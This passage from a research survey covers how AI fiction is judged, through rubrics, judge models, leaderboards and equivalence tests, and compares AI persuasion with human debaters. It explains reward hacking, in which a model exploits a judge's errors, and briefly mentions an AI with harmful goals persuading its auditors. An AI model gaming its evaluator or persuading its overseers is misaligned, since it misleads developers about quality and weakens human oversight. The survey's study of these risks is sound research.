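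## Rubrics and automated judges of literary quality

A company that trains language models may want to compare several versions within a week, and expert readers are too slow and expensive for that. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) puts one expert's assessment of a short story at $20 and about half an hour. At that rate, testing ten versions of a model on 500 stories each would cost $100,000 and take about 2,500 hours, with only one reader per story.

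Developers have two main substitutes for expert judgment. A rubric is a fixed list of criteria, which makes different readers' judgments easier to compare. A judge model is a language model that scores texts or picks the better of two. Either one is useful only if its results agree with the judgments of the experts it replaces.

### Fourteen questions about a story

The best-known rubric for AI fiction is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, from *Art or Artifice?*. It adapts an older psychological test in which people do tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. That test measures how someone thinks, whereas the new one measures the finished story. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would assess the four qualities in the original test, then sorted their 126 suggestions into 14 yes/no questions:

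- **Fluency** (five questions) includes whether the ending feels earned and whether the pacing is appropriate.
- **Flexibility** (three) includes whether unlikeable characters have convincing perspectives.
- **Originality** (three) covers clichés, form, and whether an average reader would get a new idea from the story.
- **Elaboration** (three) covers sensory detail, the development of characters, and subtext.

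A story's score is the number of questions answered "yes". To test the rubric, ten other experts, including professors and literary agents, read 12 stories from The New Yorker and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each AI story began from a one-sentence summary of a New Yorker story's plot, and the model expanded its draft to about the length of the original. Three experts assessed each story without knowing who had written it.

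The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or nearly 12 of the 14. Claude's stories passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The gap was especially large for subtext, where the New Yorker stories passed 88.9% of the time and no model's stories passed more than 11.1% of the time.

The comparison favoured the humans in some ways. The magazine's editors had chosen its stories from many others, while nobody had selected the best AI stories. Some AI drafts may also have needed up to 20 rounds of expansion, which probably hurt their pacing. The experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, which may have lowered their ratings. But the experts more often took Claude's stories for an amateur's work, and Claude's stories still passed only 30% of the tests. So the gap was probably real for these models, which are now several generations old.

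The experts agreed moderately on individual questions (average kappa 0.41) and more strongly on total scores (correlation 0.69), partly because adding up 14 answers lets some disagreements cancel out. The choice of stories also raised the correlation, since experts who agreed only on which story was the professional one would still have produced a fairly high correlation. Agreement would probably be lower on 48 stories all written by professionals.

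The three models then answered the same questions about the same stories. Their average kappa with the experts' majority verdict was between −0.01 and 0.04, so they agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance. A model given a rubric that asks about clichés may still fail to recognise them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric may favour "highbrow" Western fiction. A story told entirely from one person's viewpoint could lose a point for lacking diverse perspectives, and one with a deliberately unresolved plot could lose a point for its ending.

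Very short fiction needs a different rubric from longer fiction. Readers have to supply most of the story themselves, so a complete plot would be a poor criterion. In a one-sentence example by Edmundo Valadés, the sirens howling through a city are searching for Ulysses. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) proposes GrAImes, a rubric for Spanish microfiction of up to 300 words. Its 15 questions follow the way publishers assess submissions, and they cover originality, the effect on the reader and, to some extent, commercial potential.

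Literary scholars used GrAImes to rate microfictions by human writers, and the ratings tended to rise with the author's expertise. In a separate experiment, readers slightly preferred stories by ChatGPT-3.5 to those by a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-2. Both samples were small. Neither experiment compared human stories with AI stories, so the results can't show which were better.

### Whose taste to measure

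A judge model has to imitate somebody's taste, and readers disagree. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction while others find the reverse. They combined five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. For four of these, they report how often readers preferred the AI text:

| Texts | AI writer | Human writers | Readers | AI preferred |
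|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | Average writers | Business students | 57.59% |
| Stories from one prompt | 12 models | Writing students | Literature students | 22.95% |
| Synopses of invented films | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | Literary experts | 13.12% |
| Short stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | New Yorker authors | Creative writing experts | 2.16% |

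Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer, then checked which features most affected its predictions. The readers fell into two groups: mainly lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability and sentence complexity, and mainly experts, whose choices depended more on themes, rhythm and emotional variation.

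This is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but they could also reflect the skill of the human writers, who were better in the table's studies with more expert readers. The business students compared a small model with average writers, while the creative writing experts compared chatbots with authors published in The New Yorker. Business students might also have preferred the New Yorker stories to the chatbots'.

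The two groups of readers may partly reflect differences between the datasets instead of differences in taste, because each reader's model learned only from the texts in that reader's dataset. A better test would give the same stories to both kinds of reader, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did with their imitations of named authors.

### Training a judge

The simplest judge model is an ordinary chatbot with instructions to pick the better text. Reward models, which companies also use when they train chatbots, learn to score texts from people's choices between pairs. Many of them use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

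P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the model gives 2.0 to the story people preferred and 0.8 to the other. The formula gives the preferred story a 77% chance of winning, and the model's penalty, or loss, is −ln(0.77), about 0.26. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 23% and the loss 1.46. Training adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce its average loss. It doesn't include a definition of good writing, so the model will use anything that predicts people's choices, including length.

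Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. Older posts have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Because the longer story won in 65% of these pairs, they also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A judge trained without this correction had more data but was less accurate, and it usually chose the longer story.

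On 2,480 new pairs of stories, the best trained judges agreed with the voters 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers tested each general-purpose model with the stories in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any effect of order. Training one type of judge to explain its reasoning before deciding lowered its accuracy to 72%.

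These stories were all by Reddit users, and the trained judge was much less useful on new stories by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories per prompt for 40 prompts, and the judge ranked them. Crowd workers preferred the judge's favourite only 57% of the time and its least favourite 41%, although the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Either the judge was poor at assessing AI fiction or the stories were too similar for readers to care much about the difference.

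### From choices to ratings

A leaderboard combines thousands of pairwise choices into one rating per model. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, has a category for creative writing. The best-known rating method is Elo, which comes from chess:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

If model A has 1,100 points and model B has 1,000, A should win 64% of the time. If B wins, and the leaderboard multiplies the difference between the actual and expected results by 32, A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B gains the same number. The new ratings are 1,080 and 1,020. If A had won, it would have gained only about 12 points from B, because that result was more likely.

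Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A leaderboard can also fit the formula to all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. A model that wins 75% of its comparisons with another will then be about 191 points ahead, since 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) ≈ 191.

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave them unchanged. A ranking of only models therefore can't show whether the top model writes as well as a novelist or much worse. To find out, a leaderboard's operators could enter stories by skilled writers as if they came from another model. If readers preferred those stories to the top model's in 75% of comparisons, the writers would be rated 191 points higher.

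### How well judges agree with experts

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) includes skilled human writers in its Writing Quality Benchmark (WQ). The benchmark tests judges on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, and experts made the comparisons in four of them. The table shows how often several judges agreed with the human verdicts. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judge | One AI and one human text (Synthetic Mirror dataset) | Two human texts (Style Mimic dataset) | Average of all five datasets |
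|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 99.8% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, the AI-text detector | 100.0% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o disagreed with the experts on more than 90% of the pairs in the first column, where the human text was nearly always the right answer. In another example from the paper, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, the Nobel laureate in literature. Earlier research found that models tend to favour their own writing, but GPT-4o's results could also come from a general preference for polished AI prose.

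The best reward model was trained on about 1,000 AI paragraphs that experts had edited, on the assumption that each edited version was better than the original. This avoids a weakness of ordinary preference data, in which people may have to choose between two bad texts. Its average of 74.3% is the highest in the table, but much of its lead may come from recognising AI writing. Pangram, which doesn't measure quality, got every pair in the first column right. When both texts were human, the trained model was no better than o1 or o3.

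This may also explain why Claude did fairly well on *LitBench*, where every story in the main test had a human author. General-purpose models seem to be passable judges of human writing but much worse at comparing it with AI writing, which a test of parity requires.

The researchers also used a reward model to score human and AI writing on a ten-point scale. When everyone worked from a detailed outline, MFA students had a median of 8.6 and the newest models about 7.0. Award-winning authors had a median of 8.9. But the researchers had first added 180 human paragraphs to the reward model's training data, assigning a score of 10 to every paragraph by an award-winning author and 7.5 to those by MFA students. A reward model that had only learned to give human prose high scores would produce a similar ranking, so these figures are weak evidence about the size of the gap.

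Other benchmarks rank the writers instead of the judges. *WritingBench*, by Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), has 1,239 tasks, including 242 on literature and the arts. The rest cover fields ranging from finance to advertising. A language model writes five criteria for each task, and a trained judge scores the answer on each criterion from 1 to 10. The researchers report 83% agreement with human judges, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods that use the same criteria for every task. DeepSeek-R1 led the published ranking with a score of 8.55, but the ranking covers only models from early 2025 or earlier.

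EQ-Bench focuses more narrowly on stories. Wu and colleagues count 241 tasks in it, all built from templates. A high rank on either benchmark means a model did better than other models, and neither ranking includes skilled human writers.

### What happens when the judge knows the author

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how labels affect human and AI judges. It used *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells a dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 models which text matched each style better.

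| Authorship labels | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI text's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. The human label had also helped in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, but here its effect was two and a half times as large for the models as for people. The models showed a similar bias when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the labels described the AI as award-winning, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result.

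One of the exercises has to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose it 63.9% of the time when it had a human label, compared with 28.9% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose the faulty version less often when it had a human label, though only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

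In a larger experiment with 14 models, swapping the authorship labels changed the models' choices in 32.5% of cases. Their explanations changed too. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science fiction vocabulary when the text was labeled as his, but dismissed the same words as excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it preferred a text.

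Developers can avoid a judge's bias towards human authors by hiding who wrote each text, but the judge may still be biased towards AI prose. In the WQ benchmark, GPT-4o saw no author labels and still chose the AI text in most comparisons with human writing.

### Writing for the judge

Developers also use judges to improve a model's writing. They may generate many drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the model to produce text that scores well. Either method can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores higher by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

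Some of the gain is illusory even when the judge has no consistent bias. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's random errors vary by the same amount. The best-scoring of 20 drafts will score about 2.6 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.3 points above average, with the judge's random errors accounting for the rest.

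Consistent biases are worse than random errors. If a judge slightly favours ornate prose, each round of training may add more metaphors, raising the score even after readers have had enough of them and the writing is getting worse.

There is some evidence that training on human preferences makes models' writing less original. Marco and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues in which such training lowered models' scores on a "Creativity Index" by about 30%. The index is lower when more of a text could be pieced together from phrases already on the web. Unoriginal phrasing isn't always bad writing, but expert readers are likely to mind it more than most readers do.

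*WritingBench* shows how hard it can be to tell real improvement from reward hacking. Wu and colleagues used their judge to select training examples for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score rose from 7.43 to 8.49, above ChatGPT-4o's 8.16. They see this as evidence that the judge can recognise good writing. But the same judge marked the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. The researchers also used a second benchmark, which helps, but blind ratings by expert readers would be a better check.

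Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their reward model this way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts, and fine-tuned versions of the same models produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts from each set without using the reward model's scores. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the original draft.

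All three texts came from AI, so the reward model couldn't have succeeded just by telling human writing from machine writing. Individual writers also agreed with it more often when its scores were further apart, from 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three points. These results are good evidence that a judge trained on experts' edits can improve AI prose by choosing among 20 versions. Training a model against the same judge for thousands of steps would give the model far more opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes, so developers would need to repeat the check with expert readers during training.

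## What would count as parity

"As good as a skilled human" can mean at least five things. AI might match skilled humans on average, match the best of them, please expert readers as much, produce work that nobody can tell from a human's, or do well reliably without a person picking its best attempts. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the rest, and most studies test only one or two.

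Most persuasion experiments compare averages. The chat contests support the claim that AI beats the average elite debater in typed conversation. The Oxford-style debates and the consultants' left-wing messages suggest that AI and skilled humans are roughly equal in those formats.

Matching the best individual is much harder than matching the average. In the chat experiments, the highest estimate for any single debater was below the AI's, though each person held few conversations. The literary studies don't come close to testing whether AI can match the best writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared AI with MFA-trained writers who were imitating authors such as Han Kang, the Nobel laureate. If the model won, it would have imitated Han Kang better than those writers did, which falls far short of writing as well as she does.

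Experts' preferences may depend on how the model was prepared. The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models, but after the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the readers chose the AI's excerpt for writing quality 58% of the time. The general readers preferred the quality of the AI's writing in both cases.

AI writing can be indistinguishable from human writing without being good, since a dull AI story may be easy to mistake for a dull human one. Readers in several experiments couldn't tell AI stories from human ones, but software may find differences that readers miss. In the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, an AI-text detector caught 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, though only 3% of the fine-tuned models'. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites work by Russell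 and colleagues in which AI stories had a distinctive narrative structure, and *StoryScope* (2026) cites an analysis that found simpler social networks among the characters in AI stories.

### Why finding no difference isn't enough

The lack of a statistically significant difference between AI and human writers does not establish parity. Suppose readers compare 50 pairs of texts and choose the AI's 20 times. The win rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 54%. The interval includes 50%, so the difference is not significant, but the data fit a true win rate of 30% just as well as one of 50%. Smaller experiments are even less likely to find a difference, so if a nonsignificant result counted as parity, parity would be easier to show with fewer readers.

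*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against this mistake and recommends an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would still call "the same". After collecting the data, they check whether the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity, because a small experiment gives a wide interval and fails the test.

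The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. One is meant to rule out that the AI is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% interval entirely inside the margin. Researchers who only care whether the AI is worse can run the first test alone. This is a non-inferiority test, and an AI far better than the humans would pass it too.

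For a margin of 5 points either way, the 90% interval for the win rate has to fall between 45% and 55%. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of independent judgements needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.282 from allowing a 10% chance of failure on each side. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when both texts are equally likely to win, and the 0.05 is the margin. With 860 judgements, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either way, so the observed win rate must be between 47.8% and 52.2% to pass. If the true win rate were 52%, still well inside the margin, the chance of passing would fall to about 55%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of judgements needed, to more than 3,400.

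Two results from earlier experiments would pass a test like this. General readers showed no clear preference between prompted AI and MFA-trained writers on stylistic fidelity, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as parity. Their odds ratio of 1.06 (0.90 to 1.25) corresponds to a win rate of about 51%, with an interval of 49% to 53%. In the chat contests, the difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (−1.7 to 1.6), an interval that fits within a margin of 2 points but not 1. These results would be stronger evidence if the researchers had committed to the margin beforehand, because anyone can find a margin that fits after seeing the interval.

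*Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) calls choosing the margin the most critical and challenging step. Its weight-loss example sets the margin at half of a reference figure of 11.24 pounds. A similar rule for persuasion might let AI fall short of the elite debaters' 8.3-point effect by up to half, or about 4 points. That seems too generous for a claim of parity, but it might suit a charity deciding whether to use a free chatbot in place of canvassers it can't afford.

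With enough judgements, a result can be statistically significant and still count as equivalent. In The New York Times quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI writing. That is clearly above 50% and clearly within a 5-point margin of it, at least for the five pairs of passages in the quiz.

### Counting texts as well as readers

Adding readers gives a more precise estimate of how people in general would judge those five pairs, but not of how they would judge other pairs. Suppose the AI's true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, because both AI and human passages vary in quality. The average of five randomly chosen pairs would then have a standard error of at least 15/√5, or about 6.7 points, however many people voted. The margin of error for AI writing in general would be at least 13 points either way. Passing the equivalence test above would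 take about 77 pairs even with unlimited readers.

Most studies have many more judgements than texts, and judgements of the same text tend to agree. If one reader prefers the AI's version, the next reader probably will too, so the second judgement adds less information than the first. A standard correction is:

effective judgements = total judgements / (1 + (judgements per pair − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgements of the same pair, and kappa is a reasonable estimate of it. In the fine-tuning experiment, three MFA-trained readers judged the writing quality of each of 90 pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. Their 270 judgements therefore carry about as much information as 270/(1 + 2 × 0.67), or 115, independent ones. With 270 independent judgements, the interval for the AI's 58% win rate would be 52% to 64%. With 115, it is about 49% to 67%.

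Chakrabarty and colleagues' main analysis accounts for the fact that each reader judged many pairs, but not that several readers judged the same pair. Their published interval corresponds to win rates of 52% to 63%. On the rougher calculation, we can't be confident that experts would prefer new excerpts from the same fine-tuned models. Even 115 may be too high, because the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones.

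The evidence that general readers prefer the fine-tuned AI's writing is much stronger. The fine-tuned AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 67%, so the result is unlikely to depend on a few lucky excerpts. These figures pool both groups of readers, but 21 of the 24 readers per pair were general readers.

### Spread, failures and selection

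Two writers can have the same average rating even if one's worst work is much worse than the other's. Suppose readers rate a novelist's chapters at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an AI's chapters at 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the AI's win rate against the novelist is 50%. But about 9% of the AI's chapters score below 5, and almost none of the novelist's do. A publisher would need someone to find and replace the AI's bad chapters.

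To measure this spread, researchers have to ask the model for many attempts at the same task. Chakrabarty and colleagues' 30 fine-tuned models each produced one excerpt, so we know how the results varied between authors but not between attempts for the same author. Fine-tuning raised readers' preference for the AI's writing by as much as 46 points for one author and lowered it by 14 for another.

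Selection can make an AI look much better than its typical output. Suppose an AI and a human write equally well, so their drafts have the same distribution of quality. One AI draft then beats one human draft half the time. If someone with perfect judgement picks the best of *k* AI drafts, that draft beats one human draft k/(k + 1) of the time, because each of the k + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. Picking the best of four gives a win rate of 80%, and the best of nine gives 90%.

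Human work is also selected, since novelists discard drafts and magazines reject most of what they receive. Comparing a model's first attempt with a published story would therefore be unfair. A good test would let each side choose from the same number of drafts, or compare their work both with and without selection. The person choosing also matters, because an AI that needs an experienced editor to find its best story saves less work than one that doesn't.

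The chat experiments are the best evidence that AI can do well without selection, because the models replied almost immediately and nobody was choosing between drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants into 49 subgroups based on 14 characteristics, such as demographics and political views. The AI was significantly ahead in 45 subgroups, with estimated leads of 3.3 to 9.0 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

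These figures are still averages, so a few conversations could have gone badly without changing them much. One persuader's effect on one person is hard to measure, because we can't know how that person would have answered after the control conversation. Companies might reasonably care more about a model's ten worst conversations in 10,000 than about its average.

### The same story again

A model can consistently write good stories that are nearly all the same. *Echoes in AI* (2025) examined 100 stories and found that AI stories, whether from one model or several, often shared combinations of unusual plot elements, while stories people wrote from the same prompts rarely did. The paper suggests that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about AI's creativity, since a story that seems original to someone new to AI fiction can seem banal to someone who has read a lot of it.

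Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and 26.5% had a character named Elias, a name about 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a collection of contemporary novels. The models were small and cheap, and the prompts were as simple as "Write a story". More detailed prompts would presumably reduce this repetition, though Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts and larger models.

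The repetition doesn't simply mirror the models' training data. OLMo, one of the four models, has public training data, and only 3.8% of the stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes models towards the few remaining stories that seem safe, but they did not test this.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared short stories from a Reddit forum with stories that ten models wrote from the same prompts. The models included some of the strongest of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each comparison tested which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference story, it was the closer match 80% to 90% of the time for most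 of the larger models. A human reference story was usually closer to an AI story than to another person's story, which was the closer match only 30.8% of the time. Software made most of these judgements, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to each model because the human stories came from many different people, and two stories by one person would probably resemble each other more than two by strangers. But that doesn't explain why stories by different models also resembled one another. When the first story was by AI, a human story was the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. Switching models may therefore not add much variety.

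It is less clear how severe the problem is outside fiction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They scored how similar in meaning each model's responses to the same request were, with 1 as the maximum. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model also wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

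Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that nobody collected human responses to those requests. A high score may partly reflect the shared subject, because any two metaphors about time will have something in common. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas about the same prompt, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs from the responses that Jiang and colleagues collected passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found repetition in their own sample, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

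Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety in short responses, but Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to vary their stories. Both findings could be right, since it is probably easier to ask for an unusual metaphor than for an unusual plot.

Character names show that some repetition is fixable. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, analysed 44,782 stories by 20 models. Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

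collision rate = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of characters, and c is the number with a given name. If three of ten characters are called Elias and the rest have unique names, the rate is (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 6.7%. The models averaged 7.3%. Banning the most common names just made the models overuse new ones. The rate fell to 0.4% when the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and suggested several sets of names, while software kept count across all the stories and favoured sets that had appeared less often. No one has an equally simple way to count plots, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave variety beyond names as an open problem.

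Similarity among a model's stories matters more for some uses than others. A parent who wants one bedtime story may not mind that thousands of other children are hearing similar ones, but a magazine editor choosing ten stories for an issue would mind a lot. To test parity for the editor's purpose, researchers could give each reader ten stories by one model and ten by one skilled writer, and ask which collection they would rather keep reading.

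### Nothing yet at the length of a novel

Chakrabarty and colleagues limited their excerpts to 450 words and say that the models of the time could not sustain coherence, quality and plot across thousands of words. They defend the short format because any longer work also needs consistent voice and style, and people also build novels piece by piece. Both points are fair, but an excerpt can't show whether a model can plant a clue in chapter two and resolve it in chapter thirty. *Style over Story* (2025) cites studies in which models had trouble with long-range plot, character development and suspense.

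Researchers have tested longer AI stories, mostly by comparing AI systems with each other. *STORYTELLER* (2025) presents a system whose stories average 7,594 words. GPT-4o compared them with its own stories and gave the system an overall score of 89.4, while no rival exceeded 65. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compares four ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages. Two small language models did the scoring, and people checked samples of their judgements against the text. A hundred pages approaches the length of a short novel, but beating another AI system doesn't show how either would compare with a novelist.

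Automated judges are a weak substitute for readers here. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), their ratings agree well with people's when they rank whole systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. The survey also describes NovelCritique, a small model trained on reader reviews to assess whole books, which agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4o did. Testing whole novels on people takes a lot of time. If reading a novel takes eight hours, 860 comparisons between two novels would take nearly 14,000 hours. A more practical test might use 40 novels, ask each reader to read just one, and record whether they finished it and would buy another by the same author.

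### How persuasive is persuasive enough?

For persuasion, parity with experts may be the wrong threshold. A persuader's influence depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each one. If an AI were half as persuasive as a debater but held a hundred times as many conversations, it would have fifty times the total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so reach can matter more than skill. On this view, an AI used at scale would be a concern if it were slightly more persuasive than experts, and might be even if it were slightly less persuasive.

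An AI also has an advantage because it can keep trying without getting tired. If it has a 5% chance of talking someone into a bad decision and can try independently with 20 people who each have the authority to make it, the chance that at least one agrees is 64%. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with harmful goals could persuade the people responsible for auditing it, and persuading one of them might be enough.

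Skeptics argue that "superhuman persuasion" is too vague to test, or unlikely to happen. The term could cover offering someone a good deal, building a friendship over several years or starting a political movement. Skeptics also doubt that AI could become much more persuasive than humans. Skill at chess can keep growing because the game has fixed rules and clear results, but politics is noisy, and many famous leaders seem to have owed their success to unusual circumstances. People also resist persuasion by comparing notes, growing suspicious and refusing to listen. Evolution may have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has long mattered to survival.

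The chat experiments provide some evidence of a low ceiling on human persuasiveness. Individual persuaders hardly differed within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points when the researchers pooled the groups. Coached debaters moved people only about 5 points further than random crowd workers did. But the AI moved people about 4 points further than the coached debaters, so the limit in typed conversation is evidently higher than the human ceiling. The AI can write 300 words in a few seconds, an ability humans faced little evolutionary pressure to develop.

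Still, making more claims may not make AI much more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a smaller gain than the one before, and people don't read faster just because a chatbot writes faster. Larger gains would probably have to come from something else, such as knowing the person well or talking to them for months, neither of which these experiments tested.

Part of the disagreement arises because people are discussing two different claims. The first is that AI can persuade better than experts in a short typed conversation, which it already does. The second is that AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. That would be far more dangerous, but current evidence doesn't come close to showing it. Even the strongest persuaders in these experiments left about half of their opponents unconverted, and most of the effect had faded months later. AI could still matter in a close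 election without being that persuasive. Judging that risk requires knowing how many voters an AI can reach and keep talking to, which a comparison with debaters doesn't measure.

### The studies against the five standards

A dash means that the study did not test the standard.

| Comparison | Equal on average | Equal to the best individual | Preferred by experts | Indistinguishable | Reliable without selection |
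|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chats, AI at full speed | AI ahead | AI probably ahead | – | – | Ahead on all ten proposals |
| Policy chats, slowed AI | Level with coached debaters, within 2 points | – | – | – | – |
| Donation chats | AI ahead of canvassers | – | – | – | – |
| Political consultants' messages | Roughly level on left-wing positions | – | – | Readers often took both for AI | – |
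| Oxford-style debates | Roughly level | Model sixth of 21 | – | – | – |
| DeepDebater's arguments | – | – | Coaches rated AI higher, on three arguments each | – | – |
| New Yorker stories | – | – | Humans far ahead | Experts usually recognised GPT stories | – |
| Imitations by prompted models | General readers level on style, preferred AI on quality | – | Humans preferred | Detector caught 97% | – |
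| Imitations by fine-tuned models | General readers preferred AI | – | AI preferred, but uncertain for new texts | Detector caught 3% | Ahead for 28 of 30 authors on quality, one excerpt each |
| Sears and Weisberg's stories | Readers preferred AI, on three stories each | – | – | No general ability to tell | – |
| New York Times quiz | 54% preferred AI, on five pairs | – | – | – | – |
| Commonwealth Prize | – | – | No evidence while authorship is disputed | – | – |

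## Whether persuasion works as well for falsehoods

If an AI is more persuasive when it argues for something true, its success in changing someone's mind is some evidence that it was right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often it succeeds with true claims and with false ones:

odds that the claim is true, after persuasion = odds before × (success rate with true claims / success rate with false claims)

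Suppose a chatbot argues for true and false claims equally often. If it convinces 40% of listeners when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, two thirds of the people it convinces believe something true. If it convinces 40% either way, only half of them do, and being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true.

We can't measure this ratio from the policy chats, because a proposal to keep the monarchy is neither true nor false. Conspiracy theories make a better test, since fact-checkers can compare most of them with the evidence.

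### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and told to argue against them. A control group talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

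The conversations averaged about eight minutes. They lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in a second one. Each time, belief fell by about a fifth. The researchers contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. It was much more durable than the effect of the policy chats, about 15% of which remained after several months.

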